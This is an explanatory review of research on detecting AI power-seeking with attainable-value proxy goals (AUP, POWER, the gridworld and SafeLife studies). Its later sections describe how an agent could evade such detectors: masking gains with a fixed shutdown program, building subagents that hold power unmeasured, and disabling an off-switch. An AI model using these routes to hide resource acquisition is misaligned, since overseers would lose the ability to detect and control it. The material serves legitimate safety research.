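# Can a finite set of proxy goals detect open-ended resource acquisition?

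## Attainable value, proxy goals and what counts as a gain in power

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly on its surroundings in pursuit of an objective. In most of the technical literature, an agent's power means its ability to achieve a wide range of objectives, whatever its actual objective is. AI safety researchers want to measure that ability because an agent that accumulates money, computing capacity or access can escape the control of the people who run it, even when its assigned task is harmless. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that detecting an AI that is amassing power requires some measure of power.

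One proposal is to choose a few goals that the agent does not have, called *proxy goals*, calculate how well it could now achieve each of them, and watch the results for a jump. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward.

### States, rewards and attainable value

Suppose a company runs a software assistant on its network under an ordinary user account. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including which account the assistant holds, which jobs are running and which files exist. An *action* is anything the assistant can do in one step, such as opening a file, sending a request to the IT department or doing nothing. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *reward function* R represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. For the goal of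 keeping a certain job running on the archive server, the reward is 1 in every state where the job is running and 0 in all others. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. These parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *attainable value* of a goal, written V∗(s), is the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s onwards:

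V∗(s) = max over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The action version, Q∗(s,a), is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and then does whatever is best for the goal. V∗(s) is the highest Q∗ value among the actions available in s.

With an administrator password, the assistant can start the archive job itself, and the job runs from the next step on. Without one, it must send a request, and the job starts five steps later. A second proxy goal rewards the assistant whenever its notes file contains a particular word. It can add that word in one step under any account. With γ = 0.9, the attainable values are as follows.

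| Proxy goal | No password within reach | Password in a readable file | Password in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive job is running | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Notes file contains the word | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The second row stays constant because the assistant could already do as well as possible on that goal without the password. An overseer who watched only the notes file would therefore miss the whole episode.

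In the first row, most of the rise comes when somebody leaves the password in a readable file, before the assistant has touched it. V∗ is the value under the best possible policy, which would read the file, so an opportunity counts as soon as it exists. Taking the password adds only 0.9. The difference between actions is even smaller. If the file stays where it is, Q∗ is 8.1 for reading it now and 7.3 for doing nothing this step, because the assistant could read it a step later. A "gain" is therefore poorly defined until we choose a *baseline*, the situation with which we compare the agent's present position. The usual baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing for one step and doing nothing from the start can give quite different measurements of the same theft.

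### A finite set of arbitrary goals

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) uses a finite set of proxy goals that the designer supplies, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each. The set need not include the goal the designers care about, or anything a person would recognise as a goal. Turner's main experiments use *random rewards*, which assign each state a number drawn independently between 0 and 1. On the company network, such a draw might give 0.83 to the state in which the archive job is running and three messages are unread, and 0.12 to an otherwise identical state with four unread.

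Measuring an agent's power by its ability to achieve arbitrary proxy goals doesn't require knowing what the agent is after or which resources it might collect. If a password, a budget or a second server makes an agent better at nearly everything, it should also make the agent better at these goals, even if they are meaningless.

### POWER

The standard formal definition of power is also based on V∗. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. V∗ measures how well an agent could do on one goal, so a natural way to measure power is to average V∗ over a distribution of goals, D.

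The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and rescale what is left:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V∗(s) − R(s) ], with the average running over goals R drawn from D.

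The discount weights on future steps, excluding the present one, sum to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front is the inverse of that sum, so multiplying by it turns a total into something like an average reward per step.

Suppose the agent is in a state it can never leave, as when an operator has permanently switched the assistant off. It will collect that state's reward forever. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. Now suppose the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there. For each random goal, it settles in the better of the two states, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², which gives a mean of 2/3. The extra option therefore raises POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, even though we haven't specified what the option is for.

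The same arithmetic gives n/(n + 1) for n such options, so going from one option to two adds 1/6, while going from a thousand to two thousand adds about 1/2,000. Turner and colleagues prove that, in general, POWER can never exceed the expected value of the best reward anywhere in the environment. At least with rewards drawn in this way, an alarm triggered by a fixed rise in POWER would therefore respond strongly to a weak agent's first acquisitions and hardly at all to a strong agent's later ones.

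POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If D puts all its weight on a goal that rewards being switched off, then the switched-off state has the highest POWER of all, as Turner and colleagues note themselves. A finite set of proxy goals, averaged with equal weights, is formally just POWER for a distribution concentrated on those few goals. Whether the set works as a detector comes down to whether so lumpy a distribution moves when a broad one would. (An overseer can also watch each goal separately, and then a jump in one does not disappear into the average.)

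V∗ also counts outcomes that an agent could reach only by luck. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned the way to the three easy end states, and 5/6 with complete knowledge, although the environment has not changed. By this measure, the company's assistant gains power when it notices the password file, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. However, whoever measures power this way must know what the agent knows.

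Averaging is only one way to combine goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a metric that counts the effective number of goals a person can achieve. A later metric along these lines, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), combines attainable value with reachability, which is only whether an agent can get to a given state. Both metrics address the same concern by measuring the power that people keep instead of the power that an AI gains.

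### Open-ended resource acquisition

A company doesn't need a theory of power to detect bounded acquisition, such as an assistant obtaining the password for one server. It can list the accounts the assistant may use and log any use of others. Detection is harder when acquisition is useful for many purposes, has no natural stopping point, and takes forms that nobody thought to list.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the classic example, a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would help the robot, and so would money, which buys chess books and tutors. The goal sets no point at which the robot has enough of either. Even a goal that can be completed may not set one, because an agent that has produced exactly the thirty items it was asked for can still use extra resources to recount them.

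Omohundro mentions many ways an agent could gain resources, including trade, manipulation, theft, spying, better sensors, more efficient use of what it already has, and copies or proxy agents that act on its behalf. An inventory of bank balances, processors and credentials would catch some of these gains but miss others, such as a better search algorithm. Measuring attainable value is an attempt to avoid this problem by looking at the effect that all such gains have on what the agent could do.

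How well a finite set of proxy goals detects a gain in power depends on the kind of gain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. In the mildest kind of gain, the new set contains the old one plus some new lotteries, and only goals that favour the new lotteries benefit. In a stronger kind, the set expands in every direction, and every goal that prefers some outcomes to others benefits. Tarsney suggests that gaining money, energy or computing power might have this stronger effect. If so, a single proxy goal would be enough to detect the gain, given a sufficiently sensitive measurement. But Tarsney warns that this is a considerable idealisation, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For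 example, an agent that spends its whole budget on processors has more computing power but less money.

### Penalty, alarm and test

Engineers can use the same measurement in three ways, and evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the others.

The measurement becomes part of training when it is used as a penalty. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), lowers the agent's reward whenever an action changes its attainable value on the proxy goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports on a version with a single random reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. A penalty acts on every step of training, so the agent is under constant pressure to find behaviour that scores well despite it. AUP also penalises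 losses of ability as well as gains, which makes sense for preventing damage but is irrelevant to detecting power. Of the five small grid worlds in Turner's thesis, the one most clearly related to gaining power lets the agent disable its own off-switch. The others concern problems such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner.

When used as an *alarm*, the measurement runs while the agent is working. Safety researchers call such a device a tripwire, which *Tripwire*, by plex and Dakara, defines as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and automatically shuts it down. An alarm needs a threshold, and people have to tolerate its errors. For example, if the IT department gives the assistant a password for legitimate reasons, the assistant's attainable values rise exactly as they would if it had stolen the password. An alarm doesn't have to measure the size of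 a gain accurately, though, as long as it goes off once, in time.

When used as a *test*, the measurement is made before release, when developers can stage situations and take their time analysing the results. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for power-seeking, with resource acquisition as one of five categories. They tested what models tend to do, whereas an attainable-value test would measure what an agent has become able to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also uses "tripwire" in connection with tests, to mean a level of capability that triggers commitments made in advance, and pairs such levels with the hardest relevant evaluations that developers could run. Any test covers only the situations the testers thought of, which is a problem when the worry is about forms of acquisition that nobody listed.

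Most experiments with attainable value have studied the penalty, but the alarm and the test are the uses meant for detection. There are three positions on whether a finite set of proxy goals is enough to detect gains in power. The first is that a few arbitrary goals are enough, because any large gain in power improves an agent's prospects on almost all goals at once. The second is that a capable agent can gain power over people without changing its attainable value on the chosen goals, particularly if it has a reason to keep that value constant. The third is that overseers should measure an agent's influence over its future directly instead of using proxy goals. For instance, they could measure its empowerment, which is how much its actions determine its future situations and doesn't involve goals.

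## The case that a few arbitrary goals are enough

Seemingly unrelated abilities often rise and fall together. Going hiking makes a person slower to reach the airport, and reading a paper takes time that could be spent learning woodworking. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from these examples and ask whether the pattern holds formally, with attainable values correlated across a wide range of reward functions. If they are, an overseer can pick almost any goal and expect a large change in the agent's situation to affect how well the agent can achieve it.

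A single attainable value also responds to many kinds of change, because it depends on every route to the goal. The attainable value of keeping a job running on the archive server rises if the assistant finds a password, talks an administrator into starting jobs on request, or rents a second machine and copies the archive onto it. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The Q-functions from those three tasks would respond to messes, damaged equipment and anything else that affects any of the tasks, without anyone having to list forbidden side effects.

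There is a mathematical reason to expect the measurement to change at least somewhat when an action changes an agent's power. The measurement averages the sizes of the changes that the action makes to the attainable value of each goal in a distribution, ignoring their signs. This average can't be smaller than the size of the change in average attainable value, where gains and losses can cancel. For random rewards, the change in average attainable value is the change in POWER multiplied by a constant. The blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* uses a bound of this kind to argue that the measurement mainly tracks changes in power.

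An action therefore can't greatly raise POWER without changing the agent's ability to achieve the proxy goals, on average. But this average is over the whole distribution of goals, and large changes for a few goals can make it large. Relying on a handful of goals requires assuming that the agent's ability changes by similar amounts for most goals. The evidence for that assumption comes from two sets of experiments, published in 2019 and 2020.

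### The AUP penalty

Both sets train agents with the AUP penalty. With Qᵢ as the Q-function for proxy goal i, the penalty for taking action a in state s is a sum over the proxy goals:

PENALTY(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The baseline here is *stepwise*, meaning that acting now is compared with not acting now at every step, whatever the agent did earlier. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses count equally.

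The size of this sum is arbitrary, because multiplying a goal's rewards by 100 multiplies its attainable value by 100 without changing what the goal asks for. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total attainable value under inaction, which works as long as all rewards are positive:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

The agent then trains on its task reward R minus the scaled penalty, where the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts:

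R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

In the company assistant example, a password lies in a readable file and there are two proxy goals. For the archive job, reading the password file gives a Q-value of 8.1 and doing nothing gives 7.3. For the notes file, both give 8.1, since either one delays writing the word by a step. PENALTY is 0.8, SCALE is 15.4, and the ratio is about 0.05. If an administrator were going to delete the password file before the next step, doing nothing would be worth only 5.3 for the archive job, and the ratio would rise to about 0.21. An insensitive proxy goal, such as the notes file, dilutes the readings of the sensitive ones because it adds to SCALE but not to PENALTY. Here it supplies more than half of SCALE in both cases.

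An action that destroys all attainable value has a ratio of exactly 1. This happens in the 2019 experiments when the agent finishes its task, because the episode ends and the agent can get no more reward on any proxy goal. The net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1.

### The gridworld study

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny levels, where an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. In each level, the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and has an opportunity to do something the designers didn't want.

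- In Options, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- In Damage, the direct route runs into a pacing human, who disappears.
- In Correction, an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put the vase back afterwards.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent should leave it alone.

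When the agent caused the unwanted effect, the researchers recorded a score of −2, which the agent never observed. The default settings were 30 random rewards, a discount factor of 0.996 and a penalty weight of 0.67. Reported performance is an average over 50 trials. With a discount factor of 0.996, attainable value covers roughly the next 250 steps. At much lower discount factors, the Q-functions depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred a substantial penalty. At discount factors closer to 1, the Q-functions took more experience to learn.

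With these settings the agent went around the crate in Options, although the random rewards contained no information about crates or corners. About five random rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues treat this as evidence of correlation. If attainable values were mostly unrelated, they argue, a designer would expect to generate an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled an instruction to avoid side effects. (A later post by Turner, also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, puts the requirement at more than five for consistent results.)

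*Attainable Utility Preservation* considers another possible explanation for why so few goals were enough, which is that AUP may work by roughly preserving access to states. In a level with few states, a handful of random rewards may be enough to detect that some states have become unreachable. If so, the number of goals would have to grow with the environment. Consistent with this, small sets of goals did worst in Options, which had significantly more states than the other levels.

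#### The ablations

Turner and colleagues changed the design choices one at a time to find out which parts of the method mattered. They also tested relative reachability, an earlier penalty from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that counts only reductions in the agent's ability to reach states. "Pass" in the table means the best available outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
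|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

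Every penalty passed Options and Damage, so those levels show only that some penalty is better than none. Offset and Interference test for bad incentives that a penalty can create. With the never-acted baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped the pallet, because the penalty applied to any change from the starting state. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary by DeepMind's safety researchers of work on such penalties, reports the same kind of interference in a different level when attainable-value penalties use the starting-state baseline.

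In Correction, the one level that tests a gain in power, the agent can't both reach its goal and accept shutdown, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and fails at its task. Both penalties that count only losses failed here, since an agent that avoids shutdown loses nothing. Detecting power with attainable values therefore requires counting increases, which much of the work on side effects deliberately ignores. The one-step comparison also failed, because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next. Full AUP avoided this problem by using a model of the level to compare "act, then wait" with "wait throughout" up to the ninth step.

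The pass in Correction supports the case for a few arbitrary goals, but the test was about as easy as such a test can be. A shut-down agent cannot pursue any objective, so staying on makes a large difference to practically every proxy goal. Having a budget or a second server would not make as clear a difference. The agent in Correction also acquires nothing. It keeps the abilities it already had, which counts as a gain only because the baseline is a future in which it would have lost them.

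### The SafeLife study

A large environment should need many proxy goals if the state-access explanation is right, but only a few if the correlation explanation is right. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* by moving from levels with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells next to it. It earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. The levels also contain fragile green patterns, which don't affect the reward and which a careless agent damages. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the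 level had evolved without the agent.

A reward drawn separately for each of billions of states would take far too long to learn. The researchers instead obtained a proxy goal in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random and collected 100,000 screens. These trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each screen to a single number.
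2. The researchers used that number as a reward and spent a million steps training a second network to estimate the Q-values for it.
3. The agent trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing this one estimated attainable value. The penalty weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

For comparison, they trained an agent with the same learning algorithm (PPO) but no penalty. They also tried a cruder proxy goal, a random projection. It multiplies the brightness of each part of a shrunken image of the screen by a random number and adds up the results. The table gives the side effects of each penalised agent relative to the unpenalised one.

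| Task | Side effects with the autoencoder goal | Task reward with the autoencoder goal | Side effects with the random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells (append-still-easy) | 27.8% | higher | slightly reduced |
| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | about 75% | about equal | not reduced |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells (append-still) | 63% | lower | slightly worse than with the autoencoder |
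| Build grey patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% | 52% |

One proxy goal, designed without reference to green patterns, reduced the damage on all four tasks, although the researchers had tuned the settings on only the first. Their explanation is that destroying a pattern lowers attainable value for a wide range of reward functions, and so usually lowers it for whichever one the designer picked. This result is the best experimental support for the view that a few arbitrary goals are enough. It also counts against the state-access explanation, since one number per screen can't represent access to billions of states.

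#### Did the choice of goal matter?

The random projection's weaker results count against the claim that almost any goal will do. The projection is the more arbitrary of the two proxy goals, and it did little or nothing on three of the four tasks. The better-performing goal came from an autoencoder, which is trained to find the single number that best helps it reconstruct the screen. In this game, that number probably depends on large-scale features of the cell patterns. If so, the goal was already connected to what was being damaged, though nobody designed it that way. One of the paper's conference reviewers similarly concluded from the comparison that the choice of proxy goals seems to matter. The researchers, however, read the projection's success on append-spawn as a sign that AUP works, to varying extents, for many uninformative rewards.

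They also tried the most obvious proxy goal, the task's own reward. The agent then did about as much damage as without a penalty, because changes in its ability to earn that reward had no connection with the green patterns. This goal missed a large change, and the case resembles the notes file in the company example. Even if most goals are correlated, there can be exceptions, and an overseer with a single proxy goal has no protection if that goal is one of them.

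A much simpler penalty, which counted how many cells differed from their initial values, prevented more damage than AUP on two tasks with no randomly appearing cells, prune-still-easy and append-still, though the agent earned less reward. On append-spawn, where the level changes by itself, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing. Counting the things one cares about can work well when they don't change by themselves and one knows what they are. Attainable value works better when those conditions don't hold.

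#### Worse results with more goals

Adding proxy goals reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but when the researchers tried one, two, four and eight goals on append-still-easy, the agents with more than two did poorly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* lists this as an open question. The correlation explanation doesn't easily account for it, because the 2020 penalty is an average over the goals. If attainable values all moved together, averaging over eight goals should give nearly the same penalty as using one.

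The way the researchers built the extra goals may make this result much less damaging. They varied one setting at a time, so the autoencoder still produced a single number when they increased the number of goals. The paper describes the proxy reward in that case as the autoencoder's output. The eight goals would then have been copies of one goal, each with its own separately trained network to estimate attainable value. Averaging eight perfect estimates of one quantity gives the same result as using one, so any difference must have come from errors in the networks, the training process or chance. On this reading, the experiment doesn't show what happens when an overseer adds *different* goals.

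The networks' errors are a serious problem in any case. When the researchers had the autoencoder encode each screen with more numbers, and built the proxy goal from a random combination of them, side effects tended to increase. They report that these goals were harder to learn, so the agent presumably had poor estimates of attainable value. The penalty is supposed to depend on the best that any policy could do, but it actually depends on what a network has learned in a million steps. A real overseer would also have to rely on learned estimates.

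### From penalty to detector

Both studies used attainable value as a penalty, not as an alarm or a test, and a penalty can change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with detecting the relevant events. It may just make an agent cautious. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving altogether when the penalty's weight was high enough. The penalty may also help the agent learn. The SafeLife researchers suspect something like this, because the penalised agent sometimes learned its task faster than the unpenalised one.

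Evaluating a detector requires measurements of how far each proxy goal moved when an agent did something significant, and how far it moved the rest of the time. A reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* came close to requesting these by asking whether the penalty would be a good measure of how well the agent was avoiding side effects. The same reviewer asked for an example in which AUP penalises an increase in power. SafeLife has no obvious example, because its agent has no money, tools or computing capacity to collect and is no stronger at the end of an episode than at the beginning. The harms in both studies, except in Correction, were breakage or clumsy interference, and no environment let an agent accumulate resources without limit.

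This gap matters because attainable value treats breakage and acquisition differently. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent in state s can get to state s′ for certain in k steps. Moving to s′ can't raise the attainable value of any goal by more than

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),

because the agent could already have gone to s′ and collected everything available there, only k steps late. At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, something that the agent can obtain in a single step adds at most 1 to an attainable value that can be as high as 33. The same limit applies to losses if the agent can get back to s in k steps. It doesn't apply when there is no way back, and a single careless step can then wipe out most of an attainable value.

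*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves this bound for pairs of states that can each be reached from the other, to explain why AUP allows reversible actions such as moving a crate and putting it back. The bound means that proxy goals can register irreversible damage at its full size, but register only a small gain at each step when an agent takes resources already within its reach. Success at preventing damage is therefore weak evidence that the proxy goals would detect acquisition, even if they are as strongly correlated as the researchers suspect.

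Proxy goals may also fail to detect resources acquired at a distance. In a 2021 note, *Attainable Utility Preservation* adds that side effects show up in an agent's proxy values when the agent physically handles nearby objects, but that effects on the other side of the world need not. SafeLife's agent acted only on adjacent cells, whereas a software agent that opens accounts or hires people would acquire most of its resources at a distance. Those gains would still count towards its true attainable values, but an estimate learned mostly from local experience could easily miss them.

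Turner writes that his thesis, which reprints both studies, offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. In the post about the SafeLife results, he calls himself "somewhat pessimistic" about restraining very capable systems with a direct penalty on their impact. He has since called it a misconception that reward functions specify a trained AI's goals. This correction matters less for proxy goals than for most uses of reward, because a proxy reward only has to define the quantity that the overseer estimates.

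### Follow-up work since 2020

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the single-goal result or a clear failure to replicate it. In *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, the GitHub user udeepam adapted the method to Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games, but released only code. Most later researchers have discussed, modified or replaced the penalty.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) challenge the idea of arbitrary goals most directly in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They argue that AUP still requires designers to specify which tasks an agent might want to achieve in future, and that such penalties need some notion of which effects are good or bad. They also warn that in chaotic environments, any action leads to a very different future than inaction would, so a penalty would fall heavily on everything the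 agent does. An alarm that used the same measurement would go off constantly, and the problem would get worse as the agent became better at predicting distant consequences. AUP's results on append-spawn, the least predictable of the four SafeLife tasks, suggest that this isn't inevitable, at least for an agent with a short horizon and rough estimates.

Other papers dropped the features that make AUP interesting for measuring power. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise comparison of Q-values but penalises only negative effects, a choice that failed in Correction. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object that AUP considers only the agent's own future abilities, and they reward their agent for what others will be able to achieve after it has finished. *All's Well That Ends Well*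 replaces attainable value with a measure of distance between states. Overseers of a strong system may be unable to calculate attainable values. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the penalty but use scores from arbitrary evaluators.

The claim about power still rests mostly on argument. The review in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats that an agent which preserves attainable values has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself, but cites only the original AUP work in support.

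## The case that a capable agent can gain power without moving the chosen goals

Turner, who devised AUP, also found a way around it. If the only proxy goal is survival, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it is running and 0 once somebody has switched it off. Survival seems a good proxy for power, since money, spare servers and influence over whoever controls the off switch would all help an agent keep running. Turner expected this goal to detect all the classic AI takeover scenarios, provided overseers compare the agent's prospects after acting and then waiting a week with its prospects after only waiting.

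A skilled enough agent could still evade a check based on proxy goals. In Turner's counterexample, the agent builds a machine that watches for signs that the agent is pursuing survival and, if it detects any, keeps the agent's survival prospects at their original level. The agent can then gain a great deal of power over people while its attainable value for survival stays the same.

The company's assistant provides a simpler version. Suppose the IT department will switch the assistant off after ten steps and the assistant can't prevent this. With γ = 0.9, its attainable value for survival is 6.5. If an administrator leaves a password for both the servers and the shutdown schedule in a readable file, the assistant could soon make itself permanent, so its attainable value rises to almost 10 and an overseer would notice. But suppose the assistant had earlier installed a separate program that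 it can't remove and that switches it off at step ten regardless. Installing the program doesn't change the attainable value at the time, because the shutdown was coming anyway. When the password turns up, the attainable value stays at 6.5, although the assistant can now use every server in the company for its real task and leave jobs running after it is switched off.

The agent can't use the power it gains through this trick to live longer. Attainable value is the most that any policy could collect, including the one the agent is already following. If overseers calculate it correctly, it can't be lower than what the agent will in fact collect. The machine in Turner's example must therefore end the agent's life on schedule, even while the agent is working on its own task, because any extra lifetime would count toward attainable value.

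### Power held by a subagent

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) makes a more general argument using a gridworld. A robot earns its reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The only proxy goal gives a reward the first time any robot steps on a red button. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, its attainable value for the proxy goal is 0.43. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button, while a long, winding one stays at least eight moves away from it. If overseers heavily penalise any rise above 0.43, the robot takes the long corridor.

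However, the robot can assemble a second robot from parts beside it and send it down the short corridor. When the second robot is one move from the red button, the first robot's attainable value is still 0.43, because the first robot would need eight moves to reach it. If the first robot had walked to the same spot itself, the value would have been 0.9. The formula covers only what the first robot could bring about, so it leaves out what the second robot could do on its own.

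This requires the first robot to give up some control. If the second robot obeyed shouted orders, the first could have the red button pressed almost at once by shouting "go south", and its attainable value would rise as if it had gained another limb. Naiff and Goel repeat this caveat in their review, but think it too loose to constrain an agent much. They add that the agent could persuade a person to do its bidding instead of building anything.

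An overseer might try to add the subagent's abilities to the agent's, but it is hard to decide what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor would also pass the red button, and that it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. A robot hard-wired to go straight ahead is much like the boulder. On a company network, the overseer would have to decide whether each scheduled job, script and outside service the assistant had ever started was a subagent.

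#### Building the subagent unnoticed

The first robot must also build the second without affecting the measurement. It assembles the second robot without legs, installs a fixed program, and attaches the legs last. If the first robot could still change the program once the legs were on, it could send the second robot to the red button, and this option would change the first robot's attainable value.

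How freely the second robot can act depends on the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the second robot can be programmed to wait two turns and then do anything. Because of this wait, the first robot could still reach the red button just as fast on its own, so activating the second robot has no measured effect. From then on the first robot does nothing, so the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing and stays at zero however powerful the second robot becomes.

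Comparing with a future in which the agent never acted closes this gap. Looking several steps ahead on the assumption that the agent waits, as full AUP did in the gridworld tests, largely closes it too. Armstrong acknowledges that the second robot is then no longer completely free. It can take the short corridor, but there are limits on what it can do to the red button.

#### A subagent that becomes powerful

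Being near a red button gives an agent little power. In an appendix to the argument, Armstrong describes a corridor with glowing squares in alcoves along one side. Any robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. The proxy goal rewards the robot for being on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting, so the value it can attain depends on its distance to the nearest glowing square.

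Under a heavy enough penalty, the robot zigzags along the corridor, staying exactly two moves from a glowing square, as the designers wanted. But if building a subagent takes at least three fewer turns than the walk, the robot does better by building one. The subagent goes straight to a glowing square, learns to teleport and jumps to the blue button, while the robot stays where it is, still two moves from a glowing square.

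Counting losses as well as gains doesn't stop this. The subagent can promise to teleport the robot to the red button whenever the robot asks, after just enough delay to keep the robot's attainable value at its old level. The subagent can then take the robot apart, as long as it leaves the robot able to ask. The calculation counts what the robot could get by asking, even though it never asks.

In his reply to the example, Turner accepted that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual powers, and he called this the primary open challenge in the field. He also noted that Armstrong had quietly expanded the robot's actions to include writing arbitrary programs and issuing requests. This reservation is fair for gridworld robots but has less force for software agents, which can do both.

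Other safety methods defined in terms of a single agent have a similar weakness. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that runs a car factory and has a stop button. The agent can build a second assembly line run by a subagent that either obeys or ignores a stop signal. An ordinary agent avoids building the unstoppable version, because it cares about what happens after the button is pressed. Making the agent indifferent to the button also makes it indifferent between the two versions of the line, and restoring its preference for the stoppable one takes a further correction.

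### Why gains are harder to track than losses

Armstrong's result is lopsided. Subagents let an agent become stronger than the measurement would allow, but they don't let it become weaker. Suppose the subagent has a fixed program that determines how it responds to each thing the agent might do. For a given proxy goal, overseers measure

V(agent) = the best result the agent can get by choosing its own policy, given the subagent's program.

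They would like to know

V(both) = the best result available if agent and subagent both did whatever served the goal.

V(both) is at least as large as V(agent), because the subagent's programmed response is one of the options V(both) includes. If overseers keep V(agent) from falling below the baseline, V(both) can't fall below it either. But if they keep V(agent) from rising above the baseline, V(both) can still be far above it.

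In one version of the gridworld, the second robot has no legs, and the first must hand over its own. The first robot then can't reach the red button, so its attainable value drops to zero and a penalty on losses applies. It can avoid the penalty only if the second robot will carry out its orders. To keep an ability, an agent has to keep control of whatever provides it, so losses are safe to measure.

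A detector of resource acquisition has to count gains. In the off-switch level, penalties on losses alone had already missed an agent that makes itself harder to stop. In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that his results undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, which penalises only losses. Naiff and Goel are less reassured about relative reachability, arguing that once a subagent has allowed power to grow, a powerful enough agent can change the world drastically and still keep its own options open.

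The penalty still restricts gains to some extent, for the same reason that the agent with the survival machine couldn't live longer. Whatever the two robots actually achieve on the proxy goal counts towards V(agent), because the first robot could achieve it by carrying on as before. If the short corridor ran directly over the red button, the second robot would incur a penalty for using the corridor, because the first robot's attainable value would rise as the second approached the button. The first robot would only have to wait for the second to press it.

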